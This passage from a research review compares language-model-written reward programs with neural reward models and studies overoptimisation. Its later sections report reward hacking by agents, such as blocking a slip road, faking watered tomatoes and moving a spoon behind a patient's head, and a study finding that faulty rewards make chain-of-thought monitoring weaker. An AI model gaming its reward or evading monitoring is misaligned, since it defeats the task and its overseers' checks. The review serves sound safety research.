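Finding the best of six videos takes 5 comparisons and finding the worst of the remaining five takes 4, so five rounds take 45. The final choice takes 4 more, for a total of 49.

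The revisions are easy to follow. In one run, GPT-4 wrote rewards for making a humanoid robot run as fast as possible. The first reward was roughly 0.5 × speed + 0.25 × posture + 0.25 × smoothness. In the next round, GPT-4 raised the weight on speed to 0.6 and lowered the other two to 0.2, and the robot's score rose from 5.80 to 6.11.

The researchers compared ICPL with three methods that train a neural reward model from nothing, using between 49 and 15,000 comparisons. All the comparisons in this experiment came from synthetic labellers. Two of the nine tasks were so easy that every method got the top score. These are the other seven, and higher is better in every row:

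| Task | Best network, 15,000 comparisons | 30 programs, no feedback | ICPL, 49 comparisons | Eureka, with the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering a quadcopter | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.023 |
| Robot dog following commands | −0.730 | −0.016 | −0.007 | −0.003 |
| Ant running | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 10.86 |
| Humanoid running | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 9.06 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
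| Shadow robot hand turning an object | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 11.53 |
| Allegro robot hand turning an object | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 25.25 |

ICPL beat every neural reward model while using a tiny fraction of the comparisons, and Yu and colleagues claim it needs at least 30 times less human effort. It also did about as well as Eureka, so choosing the best and worst videos seems to be nearly as useful as an exact score in this kind of loop.

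But the comparison favors ICPL. For every method, the study reports the best of five experiments. Each ICPL experiment trains 30 agents and keeps the best, while each experiment with a reward network trains only one. ICPL's figures therefore come from the best of 150 agents, compared with the best of 5 for the reward networks.

The neural methods also ran in conditions that didn't suit them. One normally compares clips of equal length, but these tasks can end at different times, so the researchers gave it whole runs instead. Another ran without its usual technique for expanding its training data. On the two robot hands, the networks hardly learned anything even from 15,000 comparisons, so we can't infer much from those results about how many comparisons a well-tuned network would need.

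The most revealing column is the one without feedback. Here GPT-4 wrote 30 programs in one go and never heard how any of them had done. The best of these programs still beat the networks with 15,000 comparisons on all seven tasks. ("No feedback" is slightly generous, because somebody still has to pick the best of the 30, which would take 29 comparisons.)

### Trials with people

Yu and colleagues then replaced the synthetic labeller with volunteers on five of the tasks. They left out the robot dog, because viewers couldn't tell from a video whether it was following its commands.

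| Task | No feedback | ICPL with volunteers | ICPL with synthetic labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.018 | −0.020 |
| Ant | 9.35 | 11.14 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 8.39 | 9.23 |
| Shadow hand | 9.48 | 10.74 | 13.23 |
| Allegro hand | 23.88 | 24.13 | 25.03 |

The results with people's choices were clearly better on the ant and almost the same on the humanoid. Some of the improvement could be due to a better language model, because the volunteers worked with GPT-4o, while the programs without feedback came from the older GPT-4.

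The goal in the last trial was to make a humanoid "jump like a real human", and no score existed for this. Most of the programs produced an odd movement in which the robot lifted one leg and then pushed off with the other. The robot left the ground, so a rule that measured height would have counted this as a jump. In the first round, the volunteer instead chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the floor. Later programs built on this, and the robot eventually bent both legs and lowered its upper body before it took off.

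Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred this jump to the best one produced without feedback. This is good evidence that the jump looks more natural, but because all 20 watched the same two videos, it is weak evidence that the method would work as well a second time.

Counting comparisons also understates how much of people's time ICPL takes. Each round requires training six new agents, so the volunteer waits several hours for the next set of videos. A rater could make thousands of comparisons of short clips in that time. A busy expert might still prefer ICPL, but it reduces working time much less than it reduces the number of comparisons.

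### Rewards from eight demonstrations

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use a language model to infer reward programs from demonstrations, so their numbers don't compare directly with ICPL's. Their method gets recordings of an expert and of an agent acting at random, without a description of the environment or its code:

1. A language model writes a first set of Python programs, which should give high rewards in the expert's recordings and low ones in the random agent's.
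2. The computer measures how well each program separates the two.
3. The language model sees one of the better programs, together with situations it scored badly, and rewrites it. The best programs survive to the next round.
4. On some tasks, an agent then trains on the winning program, and its behaviour goes into the pile of bad examples for another round of rewriting.

The main test was BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the red ball". The neural rival was GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains a network to tell the expert from the agent and rewards the agent for passing as the expert. GAIL had 2,000 demonstrations per task and GRACE had 8. The table gives the share of attempts in which the trained agent succeeded:

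| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many tasks at once | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Go to a door | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Put an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Move two balls to opposite rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

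Agents trained with GRACE's reward programs sometimes outperform agents trained with the true reward, because the true reward is given only for success, while the programs also reward progress toward it. With only 8 demonstrations, GAIL's success rate was near zero on most tasks.

These results are impressive, but the two methods were given different inputs. GRACE's programs received a grid of codes listing the type and colour of the object in every square. GAIL's network received pictures of the grid, so it had to learn to recognise a red ball before it could learn that the red ball was the goal. Giving the network the same codes would have made the comparison fairer.

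The researchers invented the last three tasks in the table to check that the language model wasn't just remembering published solutions. On two of them, even the true reward failed to produce a competent agent, so we can learn almost nothing about the programs from those two. On the remaining task, the matching door, GRACE got less than half the success rate of the true reward. This is only one task, but it's the only one where the agent had a real chance of succeeding and the answer couldn't have been in the language model's training data.

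Sapora and colleagues also tested GRACE on four simulated robots, whose state is a long list of numbers. GRACE roughly matched the neural methods on three. On Humanoid, the most complicated robot, its two versions scored 5,809 and 5,921, compared with 6,521 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations and 6,455 for the true reward. The researchers think language models struggle to interpret such long lists. They also concede that raw images suit neural networks better than code.

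A program can also fit the data perfectly and still be wrong. With 8 demonstrations per task, GRACE's programs gave every expert state a higher reward than every random one, even in recordings the search hadn't used. But in the task with two balls, the program sometimes gave the full reward for picking up both balls and putting them down anywhere. In the task with two doors, it often ignored the order in which the agent opened them. The bad examples didn't cover these cases because they came from a random agent, which rarely gets that far. The researchers say that one relevant bad example is enough to fix each error, but a person has to come up with that example.

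When examples fit more than one goal, people can at least read the code to see which goal it rewards. GRACE was given recordings of people using a phone's clock app and wrote a reward program for setting a timer. The program gives full reward once the right digits are on the screen, even if nobody has started the timer. The bad examples came from other apps, so they couldn't show whether starting the timer was part of the goal.

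Another of its programs gives 100 points when the agent faces its target, and 1/(1 + d) points per step before that, where d is the distance to the target. An agent that stands next to the target (d = 1) but looks the other way earns 0.5 points per step. In the 100-step episodes that the researchers used, this adds up to at most 50 points, which is less than the reward for facing the target. In a 300-step episode it could add up to 150, so the agent might score higher by never facing the target.

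Sun and colleagues need only one expert demonstration, plus a written description of the task and a large set of recordings of unknown quality. They rate a reward program by how often it scores the expert's recording above the other recordings, and above copies of the expert's recording with random noise added. A program that scores the expert above 80 percent of the recordings and 90 percent of the noisy copies gets the average, 0.85. A language model then works out why the best program did better than the worst, and revises it. Rating a program this way doesn't require training an agent, which avoids the long waits in ICPL. The researchers report that the method matches or beats strong competing methods on many standard robot datasets.

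### The program or the language model?

ICPL differs from the neural methods both in using programs as rewards and in having a language model write them. The reward trees are also programs, but they were produced without a language model, and they saved almost no comparisons. The 30 programs written without feedback show how well a language model does on its own.

On most tasks, most of ICPL's advantage over the networks was present before any human feedback. On the running humanoid, ICPL scored 3.07 points more than the best network with 15,000 comparisons, and the programs without feedback already accounted for 2.14 points of this, or 70 percent. The share was 71 percent for the Shadow hand, 90 percent for the quadcopter and 95 percent for the Allegro hand, but only 23 percent for the ant. These figures are rough because they come from the same lopsided comparison of 150 agents with 5.

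Supporters of programs can reasonably reply that the form matters because prior knowledge is only useful if it can be put into the reward. A language model can do this by writing a page of Python, but it can't write out the weights of a neural network.

A language model's knowledge could also reach a neural reward model if the language model answered the comparisons and the network learned from its answers. Sun and colleagues list several projects that do this with models that can also see images. Neither the ICPL study nor the GRACE study compared its programs with a network trained this way. That comparison would separate the effect of the reward function's form from the effect of the language model's knowledge better than any of these studies does.

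Rubrics raise the same issue, since Liu and colleagues' small training set came from a much larger language model.

The language model's prior knowledge also helps most with goals that many people have had before. Programmers have been writing rewards for running robots for years, and its training data probably includes some of them. It is less likely to predict correctly what one particular person likes. The jumping humanoid is the closest these studies come to testing a personal preference, and it is also where people's choices made the most visible difference.

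### Checkers and reward models for chatbots

In language model training, the nearest common equivalent of a reward program is a checker, a short piece of code that gives 1 point if the final answer to a maths problem matches a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared checkers with a neural reward model, the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2. They trained the same small language model several times, using the same method and 5,000 prompts each time, and changed only the type of prompt and the source of the reward.

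| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 (maths) | AIME (hard maths) | MBPP (coding) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half maths, half chat | Checker for maths, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 59.6 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
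| Half maths, half chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |

The checker beat the reward model by only one point on MATH500, or five questions out of 500, even though it has access to the right answers and the reward model does not. Its lead was a little larger on the hardest problems.

This doesn't necessarily mean the reward model is good at spotting correct maths. Training on chat prompts improved the maths score just as much, and training on maths improved the coding score by 17 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. Much of the improvement probably came from drawing out abilities the language model already had, and many different rewards may be able to do that.

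The difference is large in conversation. No checker exists for open-ended requests, and training with a checker on maths problems gave a score of only 29.9 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 61.2 for training with the reward model on chat prompts. More data of the same kind doesn't seem to help, since an existing model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers scored 30.3. Language models graded these chat tests, and the reward model encouraged longer answers, but the gap on Arena-Hard remained after a correction for length and formatting, at 77.0 against 62.8.

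It is hard to say which reward needed less human feedback. The checker requires a reference answer for every one of the 5,000 problems. The reward model requires none, but only because its developers had already trained it on a very large set of preferences. Anyone can now use it on new prompts without further human labour, so the labour per project shrinks as more projects use it.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of combining the two rewards. Using the checker for the maths half raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.5, even though the chat half used the same reward model in both cases. Part of the reason may be how the two rewards were scaled. The researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the checker's 0 and 1, and a different divisor might have given a different balance between maths and conversation.

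## What happens when an agent optimises the reward, and whether people catch the fault first

People write or learn a reward function from a limited number of cases. Training then searches for the behaviour that scores highest, which is often unlike any of those cases. A reward that is right in almost every case can still produce bad behaviour, because a thorough search tends to find the few cases where the reward is wrong.

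How much a fault in the reward matters depends on how hard the agent optimises and whether somebody notices the fault in time. Supporters of reward programs emphasise the second factor, since a person can read a program before any agent exploits it.

### The true score rises, then falls

Overoptimisation means optimising a learned reward so hard that the true objective gets worse while the learned score keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave the first careful measurement of this effect. Measuring it with people would have taken a huge number of judgements, so the researchers replaced them with a reward model with six billion weights and treated its scores as the true objective. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on most of those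 pairs. Finally, they optimised against each small model and tracked the true score.

They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. When the reward model picked the best of n answers, the true score followed a simple curve:

true score = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score is 0.9 at d = 1, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and returns to zero at d = 10. At that point the agent is no better than one with no training, even though the reward model scores it higher than ever.

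These round numbers are only for illustration. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and d is its square root. Picking the best of 16 answers therefore gives d ≈ 1.4, and picking the best of 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gives d ≈ 3.2. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers, but the true score began to fall much sooner in the experiments. The researchers chose their formula for the true score using n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

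Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), where d is the distance the policy has moved. It had to move the policy much further than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, and the decline was also slower. The same distance therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation for both methods.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat guessing. The true score peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion weights as for one with 1.2 billion, so the more capable policy did not seem to reach the reward model's faults sooner. That comparison involved only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much more capable systems.

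Ordinary noise can't explain the decline in the true score. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus random noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average then has an expected true score 1 point above average. Choosing higher-scoring answers would therefore raise the true score on average, though only by half as much as the reward model's score. Because the true score fell instead, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise doesn't fit these assumptions or something else is going wrong.

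### More comparisons help, but slowly

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curve, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treated the scores of a reward model with 70 billion weights as the true scores, trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, and recorded the highest true score each could reach.

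The peak grew very slowly, roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the peak would rise by only about 41 percent if it were exactly proportional to √log M.

The theory behind this treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. A comparison provides information about only two answers, so the policy can do no better than to choose the best answer among those the data covers. The best of many bell-shaped draws improves only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Leaving out a factor for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, the average true gain can't exceed roughly

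σ √(2 · min{K, log M})

Here σ is the spread of the true rewards and K is the largest KL divergence the engineer allows. If K is well below log M, optimisation stops too early and wastes data. If K is well above log M, the extra optimisation can't bring any real improvement and risks making the policy worse. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify raising K by only log 10, or about 2.3.

The formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the smallest model's results, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than its flatness. No people took part, and Aouad and colleagues tested selection among existing answers without training a policy.

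Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing it in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO. The paper used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for the true score. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the decline in that score and may have made it worse.

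### An accurate reward model and a failing robot

A reward model can fail in this way even when it passes every ordinary test. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. A synthetic labeller used the true reward to make the comparisons. They tested each network on new comparisons, then used it to train a robot.

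| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave these failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so the robots' training wasn't at fault. In the feeding task, the average score under the learned reward was 277 for the policy trained on it and 124 for the policy trained on the true reward.

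The feeding robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. Let x be the spoon's position, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. In simplified form, the reward should have been −|x|, which is highest at the mouth, but the network learned something closer to −x.

| Position of the spoon | −\|x\| | −x |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
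| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | +20 |

In nearly all the training clips, the spoon was in front of the patient's face, where the two rules agree. Under the second rule, moving the spoon behind the patient's head scores higher than feeding them, so the robot tried to move it there.

Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion. The network relies on something that accompanies success in the data but doesn't cause it. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. The network's inputs included the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, which didn't affect the true reward. Removing these inputs greatly improved the results. But this fix requires knowing which inputs are irrelevant, and nobody can list them for the text of a chatbot's answer.

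Better test accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy either, since some networks with over 99 percent accuracy still produced poor ones. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* explains why mathematically. A low enough test error ensures that the policy can't be much worse than the best one, but for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic datasets on which a reward function with that error can still lead to a bad policy.

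### What the usual remedies achieve

The KL penalty is the standard protection in language model training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had an effect similar to stopping training early. A policy trained with the penalty did no better than one trained without it that had moved the same distance from the starting policy, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* also shows that the mismatch between test error and policy quality can persist even when training includes such restraints.

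Another approach is to train an ensemble of several reward models and be cautious about answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) calls this promising, but a 2023 paper that Aouad and colleagues cite states in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". That makes sense if the models learn from the same data. Five networks trained without examples of a spoon behind a patient's head could easily all extend −x in the same wrong direction, leaving no disagreement to reveal the error.

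New comparisons can fill the gap in the data. Once the robot starts moving the spoon behind the head, a person can watch a clip of this and reject it, which adds the missing evidence. Tien and colleagues recommend such interactive methods. However, people have to keep watching for as long as the policy keeps changing, and they see each fault only after the agent has begun to exploit it. That delay could do much more harm in a clinic than in a simulator.

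### Programs are exploited too

Hand-written rewards fail under pressure as well, and the boat race was not an isolated case. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, work with four simulated tasks whose written rewards have known faults:

- A controller for self-driving cars earns reward for the average speed of traffic. Its cars block a motorway's slip road so that other vehicles can't join.
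- A policy for lockdowns during a pandemic has a reward that omits their political cost. It keeps strict rules in place even when few people are infected.
- An insulin controller has a reward that puts too much weight on the cost of treatment, so it saves money at the expense of the patient's health.
- A gardening agent should water all the tomatoes on a grid. When it stands on the sprinkler's square, tomatoes look watered when they aren't, so it never finishes the job.

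Researchers use these tasks because the rewards are faulty, so the tasks don't show how common such faults are. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports how often faults occurred in rewards that automated systems wrote for 20 robot-hand tasks. Agents got high scores while failing the task with 10.4 percent of the rewards from Eureka and 4.7 percent of those from another system, URDP. Larger shares, 21.2 and 12.6 percent respectively, gave the agent too little guidance to learn anything. The study's researchers were promoting a rival method and had no reason to make these two look good, but their figures do suggest that useless programs are more common than exploitable ones.

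Checkers for computer code have the same weakness. If a checker runs a student's program on ten fixed inputs and awards a point for ten correct outputs, a program that only stores those ten outputs earns the point. The checker works as designed, but its author didn't specify how the program must produce the outputs.

Nobody chooses how a neural reward model generalises from its training examples to unfamiliar inputs, and its faults usually lie there. A program applies the same rule everywhere, and its faults usually come from something its author left out. For example, the traffic reward measured average speed correctly while the slip road was blocked, but it didn't include the drivers who were waiting.

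The remedies therefore differ too. Keeping a policy close to the training data helps when the reward model is a neural network, but a hand-written program has no training data, and its loophole may lie in ordinary behaviour. However, a program's loophole is the same every time, so an engineer who finds it can reproduce it exactly.

Neither neural reward models nor goals written as programs avoid the problem in general. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof about "unhackable" rewards. A stand-in reward is unhackable if no change of policy can raise its score while lowering the true one. The proof shows that, except in trivial cases, this requires the stand-in to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. A reward that simplifies the goal in a way that changes this order can therefore be exploited, at least in principle.

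### Can people find the fault by reading?

If every simplified reward may have a loophole, it matters whether people can spot it in advance. In *STL*, a paper on signal temporal logic, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that describe formal rules of this kind as interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

Siu and colleagues ran a test with 62 people. Participants saw a small grid where a blue team was playing capture the flag, and a rule that the team's plans had to obey. They had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. For example, a rule that required the blue players to avoid the red ones and reach the flag, but didn't require them to bring it home, would be faulty because a plan could obey it and still not win. Participants could answer that the rule was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed blue to lose.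 After some practice, each person judged 30 cases and earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer.

The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45 percent. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33 percent, but answering "valid" every time would give about 50 percent, because half the rules in the study were valid.

Participants leaned towards calling rules valid. They were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but wrong more often than right about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found a winning plan, without checking for losing ones. Such errors are the most harmful kind when people rely on inspection to catch loopholes, because they let faulty rules through.

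Experience with formal methods helped only a little. The 13 participants who had it tended to score higher, but their scores varied a lot, and they were just as confident when wrong as when right. How the rules were presented made no clear difference to accuracy, though people preferred English to formulas and decision trees. The rules weren't especially long, at 17 to 49 symbols.

This result may not apply to reward programs. The participants were new to the game, had little at stake, and had the difficult job of considering every plan that a rule allowed. Siu and colleagues re-examined an earlier study in which people trained in temporal logic judged whether one particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those people did better, though they also had only two answers to choose from. People may be able to use a readable rule to answer "would this throw count?" but not "is there any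 bad behaviour that would count?"

### Experts who write rewards make the same kind of mistake

The participants in that experiment were checking other people's rules. Someone who writes a reward knows what it is for and can watch an agent learn from it, which should help. People usually write rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that this was true of all eight driving papers whose authors described their process. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well this method works.

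They recruited 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, for a one-hour session. An agent on a small grid had to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Food lay in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

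A correct reward follows directly from the task, giving the agent 1 point whenever it isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available learning algorithms could learn from this reward. But 97 percent of participants added shaping rewards, and 53 percent submitted a reward under which the best policy failed the task for at least one placement of the food and water.

One participant chose these numbers:

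| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

When the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on this grid, the best policy under these numbers is to drink for ever. Yet each number looks sensible, since being comfortable scores highest and being both hungry and thirsty scores lowest. An agent that stands at the water and drinks earns 0.3 points per step while staying hungry. If it leaves for the food, it has only about a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) of getting there without becoming thirsty. Once thirsty, it can't eat, and it loses a point at every step until it gets back to the water.

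The participant had rated how good each situation was, but the agent adds up rewards over time. At least 83 percent of the experts reasoned about how good each situation was at some point, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards accumulate.

The study covers one toy problem under time pressure, and a professional team would spend far longer on a reward. Still, a reward made of four numbers is about as easy to read as a reward can be, and more than half the experts missed what those numbers implied together.

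### Inspecting a neural reward model

Nobody can read a network's weights in this way, but people can find its faults by other means. Tien and colleagues used gradient saliency maps, which show how much a small change in each input would raise or lower the reward. For the robot arm that spun round, the map made the fault as clear as a misplaced minus sign in a program, showing that the learned reward went up when the arm moved away from the target along one axis.

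Conditions were favourable, though, because the network had a short list of named inputs and the researchers already knew the true reward, so they could recognise a wrong direction. A similar map for a chatbot's reward model could show which words affected the score, but a person would still have to work out why.

Engineers can also change one feature of an answer and see whether the score changes, as Stiennon and colleagues did when they reversed who did what to whom in a summary. Benchmarks do this on a larger scale. RM-Bench's hard cases showed that older reward models favoured impressive presentation, and finding this didn't require inspecting the models' weights. However, such tests find only the faults that somebody thought to look for.

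People can also watch the agent instead of the reward. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of cheating. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained some models on a correct reward and others on a faulty one, and found that the faulty reward made the models' reasoning harder to monitor, so this check seems to get weaker when the reward is faulty and the check is needed.

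### Looking at behaviour instead of code

People may catch more faults if they can see the behaviour a reward leads to. Siu and colleagues suggest showing example behaviour next to each rule, or asking people which of several rules is right. The second is a comparison, so the method used to train neural reward models may also be a good way to check programs.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a tool that searches for situations in which a written reward would lead to unexpected behaviour, so that the designer can correct it. In one case, the tool found that the reward caused a self-driving car to crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars. A designer would probably not have thought to test this, and some of the most useful situations were easy by the usual measures of difficulty. In tests with simulated designers, the tool led to better rewards than testing random or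 difficult situations did, but how well real designers would use it is unknown.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue more radically that the agent itself should treat the written reward only as evidence of what its designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose a designer wrote a reward for a robot that crosses grass and gravel, and the robot then comes to a lake. The reward may permit driving into the water, but the designer never considered water, so the robot should be cautious and go round. Booth and colleagues' results support this view, because many of their experts' rewards were valid when food and water were close together and failed only when they were far apart.

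### Editing a clause or retraining a network

Once someone has found a fault, it is easier to correct in a program than in a neural reward model. Replacing −x with −|x| takes seconds and corrects the reward for every position of the spoon, including ones nobody has tried. The traffic designer could add a penalty for cars waiting on the slip road.

Knowing where the fault is doesn't guarantee a good edit, though. The experts in Booth and colleagues' study tried about four rewards each, and often made things worse. The researchers looked at 22 people who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts. They retrained agents on all of these people's attempts, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, an earlier attempt did much better than the final one with at least one of the algorithms. One person dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with one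 algorithm and submitted a reward that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

Correcting a neural reward model requires new comparisons that include the bad behaviour, because repeating the old data doesn't help. Gao and colleagues found that four passes through the same comparisons gave no better true score than one pass, while a single pass through four times as many comparisons gave a substantially better score. Each correction also changes weights that other scores depend on, so an engineer has to check that nothing else has gone wrong.

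Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues combine the two approaches. They keep the written reward and train a network to correct it:

repaired reward = written reward + g

Here g is the network's correction, which starts at zero. The method works as follows:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which can be quite poor. For traffic, this was a policy that imitated a few human drivers.
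3. Adjust g so that the repaired reward agrees with the comparisons.
4. Repeat.

Suppose the written gardening reward gives 90 points to an agent that stands on the sprinkler and 40 to the reference policy, which waters only some of the tomatoes. A person prefers the reference policy. The network could correct the ranking by adding more than 50 points to the reference policy's score, which would reward a mediocre way of gardening, or by subtracting more than 50 from the sprinkler agent's score. The method favours subtraction because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that score some behaviour too highly. It also discourages changes where the written reward already agrees with the person's preference.

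In all four tasks, the repaired rewards led to better policies than the reference policy, and after the first round of comparisons no rival method did better than the repaired rewards. The rivals included learning a reward from scratch with an ensemble and new comparisons, and using the faulty reward while keeping the agent close to the reference policy. Some rivals eventually caught up, but their results often rose and fell as more comparisons were added, so an engineer without access to the true reward wouldn't know when to stop.

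The labels again came from a program, which compared complete runs, and each result is an average of only three training runs. Training for longer on the repaired reward did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually made the insulin controller worse. Because the correction is a neural network, nobody can read the repaired reward as a whole. An engineer could find where the correction is large, see what the written rule had missed, and add it to the program as a new clause, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't test whether people can do this.
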